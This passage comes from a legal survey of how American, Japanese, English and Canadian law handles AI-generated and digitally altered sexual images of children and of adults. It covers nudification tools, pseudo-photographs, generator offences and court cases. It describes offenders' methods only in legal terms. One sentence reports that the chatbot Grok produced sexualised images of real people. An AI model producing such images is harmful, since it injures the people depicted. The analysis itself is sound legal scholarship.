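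The Supreme Court declined to hear Mecham's case, leaving in place a disagreement that matters most for images the maker keeps to himself. Anderson lost because he had sent the picture to the child, and that reasoning does not obviously extend to a man who shows it to nobody. The Fifth Circuit also left open whether *Stanley* might protect the private possession of altered images, since Mecham had not raised the issue. After *Anderegg*, defendants have more reason to raise it. They would have to overcome *Osborne*, which rested on protecting the children in the photographs. But those children had posed for the photographs, while a child may never learn that someone has altered a picture of them. Jason (2025), in a note in the *Alabama Law Review*, tries to answer this objection by treating the wrong as a violation of the child's dignity, which does not depend on the quality of the image or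 on whether the child finds out.

AI also makes it harder for prosecutors to rely on the Eighth Circuit's distinction. In 2005 that court upheld a conviction over an image that put a boy's face on the naked body of another real boy, because the underlying photograph recorded a crime. A nudification tool invents the body, so an AI image made from a clothed photograph is closer to Anderson's. Unless prosecutors can show that a real child's abuse went into the picture, the prosecution would have to pass strict scrutiny.

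### "Personally" in California

Federal law applies in California, but prosecutors there bring most cases under state law, and the state's statute had a requirement that the federal clause lacks. Police searched Joseph Gerber's bedroom after his 13-year-old daughter reported that he had given her drugs and photographed her in her underwear. They found sexual pictures of adult women in which he had replaced the women's heads with his daughter's. A jury convicted him of possessing child pornography, among other crimes, but a state appeal court reversed the child pornography conviction in *People v. Gerber* (2011).

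The possession offence, section 311.11 of the Penal Code, already covered media from filmstrips and floppy discs to any "computer-generated image". But the production of the material had to involve the use of a person under 18, and the defendant had to know that it showed such a person "personally engaging in or simulating sexual conduct". The prosecution argued that the pictures depicted the daughter doing this. The court held that "personally" required a real child to have engaged in or simulated the conduct, since otherwise the word would add nothing.

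The court then considered the statute's purpose, which favored the accused. California legislators had first used similar wording in 1977, long before photo-editing software was common, to stop adults from exploiting children to make pornography. The court also gave a constitutional reason, concluding that altered images are closer to virtual child pornography than to the real kind and that the First Amendment protects "mere possession" of them. It did not discuss *Hotaling*, decided a few months earlier, or the Supreme Court's remark that supported the opposite view. It left open whether the state could punish people who distribute such images and so invade the child's privacy.

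### Eight cases in Ventura County

The old wording caused more trouble once people began to make these images with AI. Erik Nasarenko, the district attorney of Ventura County, near Los Angeles, said his office had received eight cases in eight months that it wanted to prosecute but could not, according to KNX News' *AI-generated child porn legal in CA*. Experts had found that the images were AI-generated and did not show real people. KEYT described one investigation in which a man admitted using his computer to create such material to order and share it, but faced no charge.

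The figure comes from one prosecutor who was campaigning for a new law. Gerber's pictures showed a recognisable girl, whereas the pictures in these cases apparently showed no real person. In both situations, the statute required a real child. Nasarenko's description of a "dramatic void" in state law, quoted in KCLU's *New legislation signed into California law to protect children from abuse* (2024), overstates the problem. California already banned distributing obscene matter, whether or not a child was involved, and on its face that ban could have covered the made-to-order images. Federal prosecutors could also have used section 1466A. The state lacked an offence that treated these images as seriously as CSAM and covered people who only possessed them.

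### The 2024 amendments

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on 29 September 2024, and they took effect in January 2025. AB 1831 amended offences including possession and distribution. SB 1381 made similar changes elsewhere in the same chapter, adding "digitally altered or artificial-intelligence-generated matter" to the offence of duplicating or exchanging sexual images of children. This wording is technology-specific, but it avoids a common weakness of such drafting because "digitally altered" also covers a picture that someone edits by hand on a computer, without AI.

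The drafters tried to treat invented children and real ones differently. According to the California Senate Committee on Public Safety's June analysis, *AB 1831* (2024), the bill removed "personally" from provisions that required obscenity and extended them to images of what "appears to be" a person under 18. In provisions that did not require obscenity, it kept wording that indicated an actual minor. But one distribution provision covered AI images of apparent minors if they lacked serious value, which is only one of the three *Miller* conditions for obscenity, and the analysis expressed doubt that this was enough. ACLU California Action, a civil-liberties group, objected that the provision would also cover adults who merely look young. The legislature amended the bill again before passing it.

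Whether the new law is constitutional in a given case depends on the image and on what the defendant did with it. If an image of an invented child is obscene, California can probably punish people who make or distribute it, as federal law has since 2003. The definition of "obscene matter" in *California AB 1831* includes all three *Miller* conditions. If the image is not obscene, *Ashcroft* protects it. This creates a problem for the amended offence of duplicating or exchanging images, which covers AI-generated matter that "depicts a person under 18 years of age" and requires no proof of obscenity. A judge who took "person" to include invented children would give the offence the same defect as the 1996 clause. A judge is more likely to read the word as meaning a real person, much as the *Gerber* court read "personally", and leave invented children to the obscenity offences. Even then, a defendant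 who kept obscene images at home could cite *Anderegg*, though California's courts need not follow it.

Laws against altered images of real children should be easier to defend in court, at least when someone has shared the images. *Gerber* left that question open, and the four federal appeals courts that have heard such cases all ruled against the maker. The law on possession is less certain. The legislature could remove a word that the *Gerber* court had relied on, but it could not overrule the court's view of the First Amendment. Legislators declared in the bill's findings that the Constitution does not protect CSAM that incorporates the image of a real child, but judges do not have to accept that. State trial judges must follow a published appeal ruling unless another one conflicts with it. Given how the federal cases have gone, a second appeal court would have good reason to disagree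 with *Gerber*, but until one does, a man who did exactly what Gerber did still has a defence.

### Japan

Japan's national law also depends on a real child. Its Supreme Court held in January 2020 that the 1999 Act against child prostitution and child pornography covers only depictions of children who exist or once existed. The defendant, who had made computer graphics from old photographs of a naked girl, lost because the girl was real and was under 18 in the photographs, though she had long since grown up. The Act therefore does not cover fully synthetic images, so prosecutors have to use the obscenity offence in article 175 of the Penal Code, which punishes distribution and possession for sale but not private possession. Tokyo police used it in April 2025 to arrest four people suspected of selling AI-generated posters of naked women who did not exist. It is less clear whether the 1999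 Act covers a real child's face on an invented body, and local governments have begun to act on their own. Tottori Prefecture amended its youth-protection ordinance in 2025 to ban using AI to make sexual images of real children, and later added a small administrative fine, a much lighter penalty than the national Act carries.

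## England and Wales: the 1994 "pseudo-photograph" and the 2015 intimate-image offence

English law on sexual images of children stopped requiring a real child in February 1995, when a 1994 amendment took effect. Prosecutors now use the amendment's wording against AI images. In 2015 Parliament made it an offence to disclose intimate images of adults, but deliberately excluded doctored pictures. That offence lasted less than nine years, and Parliament has since passed three more Acts to deal with the excluded images.

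### "Appears to be a photograph"

The Protection of Children Act 1978 originally covered only photographs and films. By the early 1990s people could edit a scanned photograph on a home computer, and a defendant could argue that the result was not a photograph, or that the person in it was not a child. The Criminal Justice and Public Order Act 1994 extended the 1978 offences to the "pseudo-photograph", any image that "appears to be a photograph", whether made with computer graphics or in some other way. It also required courts to treat a picture as showing a child if that is the predominant impression, even if parts of the body look adult.

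A jury can apply both tests by looking at the picture. The prosecution does not have to prove that the child exists or how the defendant made the image. Appearance matters less for real photographs, since a picture of a young-looking adult is lawful if she was 18. A synthetic person has no real age, so the jury has to judge age by appearance.

Congress used the phrase "appears to be" in 1996, and the US Supreme Court struck the clause down. English judges cannot strike down an Act of Parliament, though they can declare it incompatible with the European Convention on Human Rights. In *R v Smethurst* (2001), a man who had downloaded indecent pictures of children relied on his Convention rights to privacy and free expression, and the Court of Appeal rejected the argument. A defendant could still make that argument about images of an invented child, but it would probably fail because the Convention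 leaves states so much freedom on this subject.

The picture need only be indecent, not obscene. Jurors judge indecency by recognised standards of propriety, and artistic value is no defence. Making or distributing such a picture carries up to ten years in prison, and possessing one carries up to five under the Criminal Justice Act 1988. A man in Situation A, who generates a realistic image of an invented child and keeps it at home, therefore commits two offences in England. The Seventh Circuit held that the American Constitution protects him from a possession charge.

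The Coroners and Justice Act 2009 covers cartoons, and computer images that nobody would mistake for photographs. It punishes possession of a "prohibited image" of a child with up to three years in prison, and it expressly includes imaginary children. The prosecution has to prove more than it would for a realistic AI image, because the image must be pornographic, must be grossly offensive, disgusting or otherwise obscene, and must show particular acts or focus on particular parts of the body.

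### Downloading as "making"

The 1994 Act also added the verb "make" to a list of prohibited acts that had begun with taking a photograph. In *R v Bowden* (1999), a computer repairer had found indecent pictures of boys that Bowden, a customer, had downloaded for his own use. Bowden had also printed some of them. His lawyers argued that he possessed the pictures but had not made them. The Court of Appeal gave "make" its ordinary meaning of causing something to exist, and held that a person who downloads or prints an image makes a new copy of it. It reasoned that the Act was concerned with the spread of such pictures as well as their creation, and that a download may bring into the country material that was not there before.

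*Atkins v DPP* (2000) limited what counts as "making" an indecent picture of a child. Antony Atkins, a university lecturer, had looked at such pictures online and saved some of them. His browser had automatically stored copies of others in its cache, a temporary folder. The High Court held that he had made the pictures he deliberately saved, but had neither made nor possessed the cached copies, because the prosecution had not shown that he knew about the cache.

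The court heard his appeal together with that of a man named Goodland, who had taped part of one photograph over another. The judges held that this was not a pseudo-photograph, because anyone could see that it was two pieces stuck together. They added that a photocopy of it might well be one. The test depends only on what the image looks like, which leads to this absurd-sounding distinction.

The user of an image generator fits the word "make" better than Bowden did, because the picture did not exist until he asked for it. The limit in *Atkins* still protects him if he did not know what he was getting. In *R v Smith* and *R v Jayson* (2002), the Court of Appeal required a deliberate act by someone who knows that the image is, or is likely to be, an indecent image of a child. Someone whose innocent request returns an indecent picture has probably committed no offence by making it. If he sees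 the result and repeats the request, he will find it hard to claim he did not know.

*Bowden* also made most people who possess downloaded images liable for making them, an offence with twice the maximum sentence for possession. Much of this effect is undone at sentencing, where the guidelines require judges to treat simple downloading as possession and reserve the heavier category of production for someone who creates an image at source. Generating an image with AI appears to be creation at source.

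### Hugh Nelson

The best-known AI case under the 1978 Act belongs to Situation B, because it began with ordinary photographs of real children. Hugh Nelson, a 27-year-old from Bolton, used 3D-modelling software with AI functions to turn such photographs into abuse images. Customers he met in online chatrooms paid him and supplied pictures, often of children they knew. He earned about £5,000 in eighteen months, and police caught him after he offered his services to an undercover officer. In October 2024 a judge at Bolton Crown Court sentenced him to 18 years in prison. Image offences alone would not normally lead to such a long sentence, but Nelson had also encouraged other men to rape children.

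Nelson admitted making the images, so no court had to decide whether they were pseudo-photographs. His guilty plea set no precedent, but it is good evidence that the definition works in practice, since a defendant facing a long sentence had every reason to contest it if his lawyers thought they could. The government's May 2026 factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* treats AI images as pseudo-photographs, though at one point it calls that classification only the most likely one, with the 2009 Act as the alternative.

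### Why the old definition missed the model

Nelson's customers bought pictures, but other offenders buy AI models that make them. According to the factsheet, offenders take off-the-shelf models, train them further on abuse imagery or on the likeness of one child, and sell them for large profits. The IWF found a web page with links to models that reproduced the likenesses of 128 named victims of abuse, and none of these models was illegal in itself.

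Prosecutors had one argument under the old text, that a model trained to produce indecent images was itself a pseudo-photograph, because the 1978 Act's definition includes stored data that a computer can convert into a pseudo-photograph. But a model is a very large set of numbers that contains no particular picture. An image exists only after somebody asks for it, so a model resembles a camera more than an undeveloped film. The government evidently did not think the argument was worth relying on.

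Suppliers could potentially be prosecuted under the Serious Crime Act 2007, which makes it an offence to assist a crime in the belief that somebody will commit it. Selling an abuse-image model to a man who has explained what he wants it for would seem to qualify. The Act does not cover someone who only keeps a model on his laptop, and it is hard to use against a seller who does not ask what the buyer intends.

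In 2015 Parliament made it a crime to possess a "paedophile manual", meaning any item that contains advice on abusing children sexually. The definition included making indecent photographs but expressly excluded pseudo-photographs, a broad term the law had used since 1994. The drafters presumably thought a guide to faking pictures was less serious than a guide to abuse. In 2023 the IWF found guides to making AI abuse images circulating on the dark web, and the manuals offence probably did not cover them. Section 75 of the 2026 Act removes the exclusion.

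### The image-generator offence

Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which became law on 29 April, adds an offence covering tools for creating child sexual abuse images. The new section 46A of the Sexual Offences Act 2003, which applies in England and Wales, makes it a crime to make or adapt a "thing" for use in creating such images or helping to create them. It is also a crime to possess, supply or offer to supply a thing made or adapted for that use. A "thing" includes a program, electronic information and a service, so the offence can cover a website that generates pictures on request as well as a downloadable file. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, the same as for possessing an indecent image and half the maximum for making one.

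The section never mentions AI, although ministers have presented it as a law about AI. It defines abuse images by reference to the 1978 Act, including pseudo-photographs, and to the prohibited images of the 2009 Act. The offence therefore bans tools for making these images regardless of how the tools work.

The defendant has to prove any of the following defences:

- Someone sent him the generator without his asking for it, and he did not keep it for an unreasonable time. This applies only to possession.
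- He did not know that the thing was such a generator and had no cause to suspect it. This applies to possessing, supplying and offering to supply, but not to making or adapting.
- He acted for the purposes of preventing, detecting or investigating crime, or for criminal proceedings, anywhere in the world.
- He acted for the Security Service, the Secret Intelligence Service or GCHQ in carrying out its functions, or for Ofcom, the communications regulator, in its online safety work.

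An internet company does not commit the offence by carrying other people's data, or by hosting a user's file without knowing what it is, provided that it removes the file promptly once it knows. If a company does commit the offence, any director or manager who consented to it or connived at it is also guilty. The offence also applies to British nationals and British companies that act abroad.

The section's effect on ordinary AI firms depends on the words "made or adapted for use". According to the factsheet, the offence "will not criminalise AI developers" and is aimed at offenders who optimise models for abuse images. That reading is sensible, since a company that builds a general image generator has not built it for this purpose, even if some customers misuse it. But the text has no exemption for developers, and some cases are harder. Suppose somebody removes the safety filters from a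 general model, trains it on adult pornography and sells it to buyers who he knows want pictures of children. He could say he adapted it for lawful pornography, and a jury would have to infer the intended use from how he advertised it and whom he sold it to.

A separate part of the Act lets ministers permit suitable organisations to possess such generators for purposes like testing, which addresses the legal risk that NAAG described for American engineers who test models' safeguards.

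The offence may not yet be in force. In August 2026 the official text still marked section 72 as prospective, meaning ministers had not yet set a start date. In November, Powell's *MOJ circular* reported on a Ministry of Justice notice that listed offences from the Act that had begun, including some on extreme pornography. Section 72 was not on the list, but the notice dealt with only four sections, and a separate order could have started it. Sections 73 and 74, which create matching offences for Northern Ireland and Scotland, also had no start date in August, nor did section 75 on manuals or section 77. Under section 77, a person who provides or moderates an internet service with the intention of facilitating child sexual abuse can receive up to ten years in prison. That offence could cover a website built to generate abuse images, but only if the prosecution proves the intention.

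One power did take effect as soon as the Act became law. Border officers who reasonably suspect that a traveller's phone or laptop holds abuse images, including pseudo-photographs, can require a scan of it. The scan takes about fifteen seconds and compares the files with a police database of known images. It will miss an image the traveller has just generated, because that image won't be in the database even though the legal definition covers it.

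### The 2015 offence and its exclusions

For adults, Parliament began by legislating against "revenge porn". Section 33 of the Criminal Justice and Courts Act 2015, in force from April 2015, made it an offence to disclose a private sexual photograph or film without the consent of a person who appeared in it and with the intention of causing that person distress. The maximum sentence was two years in prison.

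The 1994 test asks only whether an image *appears* to be a photograph. In 2015 the drafters required that the image appear to include a photograph and also that it *in fact* include one. A likeness of a woman that software had generated from scratch would have failed at that point, however convincing it was. The Act then dealt with edited photographs. It allowed for alteration in general, so a man could not escape by cropping a genuine nude or changing its colours. But a picture did not count as private and sexual in any of these cases:

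- it did not include any photograph that was itself private and sexual;
- it was "only private or sexual by virtue of the alteration or combination" with another image;
- the victim appeared alongside the sexual content only because of the alteration.

In Situation C, someone alters a clothed photograph of a woman so that she appears naked and sends it to other people. These rules excluded that case because the original was neither private nor sexual, and only the editing made it look so. The last rule also excluded the case of a man who put a colleague's face on a real pornographic photograph, because she was in it only through his editing. It is hard to think of a sexual deepfake of an ordinary person that this section would have covered.

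Excluding fakes makes sense if the wrong is a breach of privacy, and in 2015 a good fake took skill to make. But a woman can lose her job or her peace of mind over a fake just as she can over a real picture, and the drafters knew fakes existed, since they wrote three rules to exclude them. By contrast, Scotland's Abusive Behaviour and Sexual Harm (Scotland) Act 2016 covered altered images from the start, although it required an original captured by photography or filming, which probably leaves out a likeness generated entirely by AI.

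English prosecutors had to use other laws. In 2018 a London court jailed a financial worker for 16 weeks for harassment after he put doctored pictures of an intern on pornographic websites. Harassment requires a course of conduct, which means at least two incidents, so it was unlikely to cover a man who sent one fake picture once. Other offences covered grossly offensive or indecent messages, but they targeted the message rather than the harm to the woman pictured.

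### From intent to consent

The 2015 offence also had a narrow mental element. A prosecutor had to show that the defendant meant to cause distress, and under the Act a court could not infer this intent merely because distress was the natural and probable result. A man who said he had shared a picture to amuse his friends or to show off therefore had a real defence.

The Law Commission, the independent body that advises on reform of English law, reported on intimate image abuse in July 2022. It recommended that the law cover images that only appear to show the victim, including altered ones. It also proposed a basic offence of taking or sharing an intimate image without consent, whatever the motive, and more serious offences for people who do so to cause humiliation, alarm or distress, or for sexual gratification. Threatening to share an intimate image would be a separate offence.

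The Online Safety Act 2023 adopted most of this for sharing. Its new section 66B of the Sexual Offences Act 2003 replaced the 2015 offence on 31 January 2024. It makes it an offence to intentionally share a photograph or film that "shows, or appears to show" another person in an intimate state, without that person's consent and without reasonably believing that they consent. "Photograph" includes a computer-made image that appears to be one. Parliament had in effect extended the 1994 test for images of children to images of adults.

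Brandon Tyler, a 26-year-old from Essex, was among the first people charged with sharing deepfakes under the new section. He took pictures from the social media accounts of about twenty women he knew, altered them to look pornographic, and posted them on a forum with the women's names and other personal details. The 2015 Act would not have covered these altered pictures. Tyler pleaded guilty to sharing intimate images for sexual gratification and to a series of harassment offences, and in April 2025 a judge at Chelmsford Crown Court sentenced him to five years. The sharing offence has a maximum of two years, so harassment must account for much of the total.

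The case for basing the offence on consent is strong where somebody has shared an image. The victim suffers much the same injury whether the man wanted to hurt her, impress his friends or earn money, and she can testify that she did not agree, whereas only he knows his motive. The usual objection is that such an offence criminalises thoughtless people, particularly teenagers who forward a picture. The 2023 Act meets this objection partly by grading the offences. The basic offence is tried only in a magistrates' court, carried a maximum of six months in prison when it began, and allows a defence of reasonable excuse. For a longer sentence, a prosecutor must prove the intention to cause alarm, distress or humiliation, or the purpose of sexual gratification.

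### Making a picture and showing it to nobody

The 2023 Act did not cover someone who makes a deepfake of a colleague without sharing it. The Law Commission had advised against creating such an offence because it thought that making an image did less harm than sharing it, that police would struggle to enforce a ban on something people do alone, and that the law might punish too many people.

By 2024 nudification tools had made sexually explicit deepfakes common, and the Conservative government proposed making it an offence to create one without consent. Prosecutors would have had to prove that the maker wanted sexual gratification or meant to cause alarm, humiliation or distress. The bill fell when the Prime Minister called an election. Charlotte Owen, a Conservative member of the House of Lords, then campaigned for an offence that depended only on consent. Her side argued that under a motive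 test any defendant could claim to have been joking, experimenting with the software or making art. The new Labour government at first also preferred a motive test. It dropped the test in early 2025, while the Lords were debating its Data Bill, which became the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025.

Section 138 of that Act makes it a crime to create a "purported intimate image" of an adult without her consent, unless the maker reasonably believes that she consents. The image must look like a photograph or film of her but not be merely that. Asking someone else to create such an image is also a crime, which matters because men post photographs of women online and ask strangers to digitally undress them. A defendant who pleads reasonable excuse has to prove it. Images of children needed no such provision because the 1978 Act has covered making them since 1995.

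The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 5) Regulations 2026*, signed by a junior justice minister on 15 January 2026, brought the offences in section 138 into force on 6 February, more than seven months after the Act had passed. The timing was partly due to Grok, the chatbot whose sexualised images of real people had by then led Ofcom to investigate the social network X.

Consent is a less obvious basis for this offence than for the sharing offence, because a woman may not know that a stranger has altered her picture if the stranger never shows it to anyone. The American lawyer Dean Boland made a similar point about altered pictures of children, but the Sixth Circuit was not persuaded. Supporters of the English offence reply that the maker has, in a sense, used her body without asking, and that a file on a phone could easily end up in a group chat through carelessness. Both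 points are fair, though the second would justify a milder penalty than the one for sharing. The offence is probably most useful when police find images while investigating something else, or when a victim discovers them on a partner's or colleague's device.

The creation offence has no more serious version, so a man who makes a hundred images of a former girlfriend to torment her, but has not yet sent any, commits the same offence as a man who makes one out of curiosity. Judges can reflect the difference in the sentence, but only within a low maximum. A graded offence like the one on sharing would have avoided this, but it would have brought the argument about motive back into the serious cases.

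### Nudification tools

The 2026 Act also made it an offence to provide tools for making fake nudes of adults. Section 99 covers anyone who builds or adapts a tool for generating purported intimate images, and anyone who supplies such a tool or offers to. The maximum sentence is three years. The section has been in force since 29 June 2026, unlike the one on child abuse image generators. Possessing such a tool is not an offence, so a man who downloads a nudification app commits an offence only if he uses it on someone without her consent or asks another person to.

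The section judges a tool's purpose by an objective test. It is enough that a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would think the defendant made or supplied it for this use. Calling an app a fashion aid would do little to help a developer whose advertisements show women's clothes being removed. The definition of the tool does not mention consent, so on its face it also covers a program for adults who want fake nudes of themselves. The supplier of such a program would have to prove, as a defence, that he took all reasonable steps to prevent people from making images of others without consent. This defence is demanding, but it makes clear what a lawful business has to do.

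The same defence gives the makers of general image generators some protection if a court ever decides that the section covers their product. Section 72 has no equivalent defence for abuse images of children, presumably because no precaution could make a tool built for that purpose acceptable.

The Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026), a ten-page guide for police, came out on 15 October, more than three months after the offence took effect. Enforcement will be hardest against suppliers abroad. As with section 72, the Act covers British nationals and companies wherever they act, but many of these apps have no visible connection with Britain. Prosecutors could argue that a foreign company offers its tool in England whenever a user there can buy it, but they would still have to find the people behind it and bring them to court.

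| Law | Conduct | What the law requires | Maximum when enacted | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 Act | Disclosing a genuine private sexual photograph or film | No consent, and intent to cause distress | 2 years | April 2015 to January 2024 |
| 2023 Act, basic offence | Sharing an image that shows or appears to show someone in an intimate state | No consent and no reasonable belief in it | 6 months | 31 January 2024 |
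| 2023 Act, serious offences | The same | Also intent to cause alarm, distress or humiliation, or a purpose of sexual gratification | 2 years | 31 January 2024 |
| 2025 Act | Creating or requesting a fake intimate image of an adult | No consent and no reasonable belief in it | 6 months | 6 February 2026 |
| 2026 Act, section 99 | Making or supplying a nudification tool | A reasonable person would see that this is its use | 3 years | 29 June 2026 |
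| 2026 Act, section 72 | Making, possessing or supplying a generator of child abuse images | Someone made or adapted it for that use | 5 years | No start date in August 2026 |

### Removal within 48 hours

Because a conviction does not remove an image from the internet, section 100 of the 2026 Act, also in force since 29 June, puts a duty on platforms and search engines. When the person in an intimate image, or somebody acting for her, reports it, a platform must take it down as soon as reasonably practicable and within 48 hours. The platform must also remove any other copy it identifies as the same or substantially the same, so she should not have to report each repost. A search engine has the same 48 hours to stop the image appearing in its results.

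The duty covers altered and generated images because its definition comes from the 2023 sharing offence. If Parliament had kept the 2015 wording, a platform could have refused to remove a deepfake by arguing that it broke no intimate-image law.

A person reporting an image must identify it, give contact details and declare that they are acting in good faith. The platform may refuse if it considers that the image does not meet the definition, or that the person reporting it is neither the subject nor her representative. It must offer a fast complaints procedure to people whose reports it rejects. The duty is to run "proportionate systems and processes designed to" remove such images in time, so a single late removal would not necessarily be a breach. If Ofcom finds a breach, it can order the company to take particular steps, and failing to take them without reasonable excuse is a crime. *Online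 Safety* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Osborne Clarke, stresses that individuals can be criminally liable.

Section 102 will also let courts order an offender to delete the images he holds, including other intimate pictures of the same victim, whether real or fake. As of August, this power had no start date. It will apply only to offences, such as making a deepfake, that he commits after it starts.

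## Canada: two acquittals and the 2026 amendment

Canada's intimate-image offence took effect on 9 March 2015, a month before England's. It never required proof that the offender meant to cause distress, so Canada avoided one of the faults England later had to correct. The Canadian Act did not mention doctored pictures, which the English Act expressly excluded. Ten years later, trial judges in Ontario and Nova Scotia had to decide whether the Canadian offence covered them. Both acquitted, and in June 2026 Canada's Parliament rewrote the definition.

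### "Recording" and "representation"

Section 162.1 of the Criminal Code makes it a crime to share, sell or advertise somebody's intimate image, if the offender knows that the person does not consent or is reckless about it. The 2015 definition of an intimate image began with "a visual recording of a person made by any means" and gave photographs, film and video as examples. It then set three conditions:

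- the image shows the person naked, with "his or her genital organs or anal region or her breasts" visible, or taking part in explicit sexual activity;
- at the time of the recording, the circumstances gave rise to a reasonable expectation of privacy;
- the person still has that expectation when the offender shares the image.

The phrase "made by any means" is technology-neutral, but the noun before it is narrower. A recording normally captures something that happened.

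Section 163.1, the Code's provision on CSAM, instead covers photographs, films and any other "visual representation", whether or not it was made by electronic or mechanical means. It punishes making and possessing such images as well as sharing them. In *R c Larouche* (2023), a Quebec man had made sexual deepfakes of children and kept them with his collection of real CSAM. *Legal Definitions of Intimate Images in the Age of Sexual Deepfakes* (Dunn, 2024) described this as the only reported Canadian prosecution for deepfakes under section 163.1 up to that time, though courts had earlier convicted people over images made with photo-editing software. The judge refused leniency to "mere tinkerers" with existing images of abuse. In *R v Legault* (2024), a British Columbia court also sentenced a man over deepfakes. Both men had pleaded guilty, so neither court heard a real dispute about the definition,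 but few Canadian lawyers seem to doubt that it covers AI images.

Section 163.1 also covers pictures of children who do not exist, because the Supreme Court of Canada held in *R v Sharpe* (2001) that "person" in that section includes imaginary people. The Court made an exception for a picture that someone creates alone and keeps solely for personal use. A man in Situation A, who generates an image of an invented child and keeps it at home, might rely on that exception, but it is unclear whether he created the image "alone" if a company's image generator produced it.

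### The 2013 warning

The wording of section 162.1 goes back to a June 2013 report, *Cyberbullying and the Non-consensual Distribution of Intimate Images*, by a working group of federal, provincial and territorial officials. The group rejected an offence that depended on malicious intent because intent would be hard to prove. It preferred an offence based on privacy, similar to the existing crime of voyeurism.

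The group wanted the law to protect only real and identifiable people, and to leave out cartoons that did not affect anyone's privacy. But it also recorded "considerable concern that altered images could provide an easy defence" if the definition was too restrictive, and said that the offence should not require an unaltered image. The government introduced Bill C-13 that November, after the suicides of two teenagers, Rehtaeh Parsons and Amanda Todd, whose intimate images others had shared online. The bill created the offence but did not settle whether it covered altered images. The most likely reason is that the drafters borrowed the phrase "visual recording" from the voyeurism offence, where it caused no trouble because a voyeur watches or films a real person.

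The warning is ambiguous. The phrase "easy defence" fits the case of an ex-boyfriend who retouches a genuine nude and then argues that the result is no longer a picture of his victim. The report does not make clear whether the officials also had in mind a woman's face on a stranger's body. Canadian courts first considered that situation in a case that apparently did not involve AI.

### A wife's head on another body

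In *R v NK* (2025), which the press called the Kapoor case, Ontario prosecutors charged a man with sending two photographs of his wife to a stranger over Snapchat. According to The White Hatter, a blog about online safety, the couple's daughter found the pictures on his phone. One showed his wife in a bra and was taken in their bathroom without her knowledge. The other was a digital manipulation that put her head on somebody else's naked body.

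Justice Brian Puddington acquitted him on both. The bra photograph did not show enough nudity. The definition required "the person" to be nude or to expose "his or her" body, and the body and breasts in the fake were not hers. The judge reasoned that Parliament would have covered such pictures specifically if it had meant to. He called the conduct "morally reprehensible and, frankly, obscene", according to CP24's *Man accused of sharing fake nude image of wife did not commit a crime*.

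Puddington found support in Bill C-63, the Online Harms Act, which the government had introduced in February 2024 and which died when Parliament was prorogued in early 2025. The bill would have made social media companies remove certain content, including images that falsely showed someone as nude "in a reasonably convincing manner". He took this as an acknowledgment that section 162.1 did not reach fakes. The inference is weak, because Parliament never passed the bill and its definition of intimate content was for regulating platforms. The bill also left the definition in section 162.1 alone, which is at least as consistent with the view that the Code needed no change. His reading of "his or her" is a better reason, since those words are hard to apply to someone else's body.

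### Five women from Halifax

The second acquittal involved AI directly. In *R v MSK* (2026), Judge Bronwyn Duffy of the Provincial Court of Nova Scotia tried a man over pictures of five women who had attended high school with him in Halifax and graduated in 2018. They had known of him but were not his friends. He found ordinary photographs of them on Facebook and other social media and used nudification tools, including ClothOff, to make the women look naked. Between November 2023 and February 2024 he sent the results to some of the women and to another person. One woman received fake nudes of herself and of a second woman, who received a fake of a third. The case is a clear example of Situation C.

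He pleaded guilty in March 2025 to criminal harassment and to sending an obscene picture. The remaining charge, under section 162.1, went to trial in February 2026 without any witnesses because the lawyers had agreed on the facts. They also agreed that he had sent the images without consent and that the images showed nudity. They disputed whether the pictures were visual recordings of a person and whether the women had the necessary expectation of privacy.

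### Is a generated picture a recording?

The prosecution's best precedent was *R v Walsh* (2021), in which the Ontario Court of Appeal held that a FaceTime video call was a visual recording even though nothing was saved. The court found nothing in section 162.1 suggesting that an image had to be reproducible. It reasoned that limiting "recording" to older technology would prevent the law from keeping up with new ways of exploiting people sexually. The prosecutor in Halifax, Adam McCulley, argued that an image therefore did not have to be recorded in the usual sense. He said a convincing nude of an identifiable woman damaged the dignity and sexual integrity that the offence existed to protect, whether a camera or a computer had produced it.

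The defence replied that *Walsh* extended the law only slightly, because FaceTime, like earlier video technology, transmits images of a real person, whereas generative AI invents the body. The defence added that Parliament could not have been thinking of AI images in 2014, since deepfakes appeared only in 2017. This second argument is weaker than it seems, because people were already editing photographs by hand in 2014 and the working group had discussed altered images the year before.

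Two Canadian law professors had already disagreed. Dunn, of Dalhousie University, wrote that on a plain reading section 162.1 appeared to cover only authentic images, though no court had yet tested it. Robert Diab, of Thompson Rivers University, asked in a January 2025 blog post, "Are sexual deepfakes not a crime in Canada?" He accepted that the plain reading supported Dunn's view but argued that courts were not bound to adopt it. He relied on *R v Paré* (1987), in which the Supreme Court rejected a narrow reading of the murder provisions. Paré had killed a boy about two minutes after indecently assaulting him. The Court rejected his argument that he had not killed the boy "while committing" the assault, because it thought it arbitrary to let so much depend on two minutes.

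Diab considered it just as arbitrary to exclude convincing fakes. A man could doctor a nude of his partner before posting it, then say that the body was not hers. Diab also asked why a doctored picture should not count if it looks as real as a grainy but genuine photograph that does.

His first example is strong, but it starts from a genuine nude, as the working group's warning probably did. A court could hold that a retouched recording is still a recording and yet acquit someone who used a clothed photograph. The strength of the second example depends on what the offence is for. The grainy photograph reveals the woman's body to strangers and the fake does not, which matters if the wrong is exposing something private, but matters very little if the wrong is making her appear naked to people who will believe it.

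The contrast with section 163.1 also favours Dunn. Courts usually presume that a legislature uses different words in one statute to mean different things, and Parliament used "visual representation" in that section but "visual recording" in this one. In *Paré*, the Court had to decide how closely two real events must be connected, and it could read "while" more broadly without much strain. Describing an invented body as a recording of a particular woman strains the language more.

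### An expectation of privacy

Before deciding whether the pictures were recordings, Duffy asked whether the women would have had a reasonable expectation of privacy in them if they were. She used the approach in *R v Jarvis* (2019), where the Supreme Court convicted a teacher of voyeurism for secretly filming female pupils' chests with a camera hidden in a pen. The Court held that people do not give up all privacy by being where others can see them, and that judges should consider factors such as the place, what was recorded, how it was recorded and whether the person knew about it.

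The defendant in Halifax had made the pictures secretly, and they showed the most private parts of the body in realistic detail. The women had posted clothed photographs publicly. Duffy held that doing so did not mean they had to expect someone to turn the photographs into nudes, and that easy access to the technology did not lower what they could reasonably expect. Three judges in *Jarvis* had proposed a different test, which asks whether the conduct reduced the person's control over her image and infringed her sexual integrity. Duffy thought the defendant's conduct had done both. She did not find that he had acted for a sexual purpose, because the agreed facts did not establish one, but that finding was not necessary.

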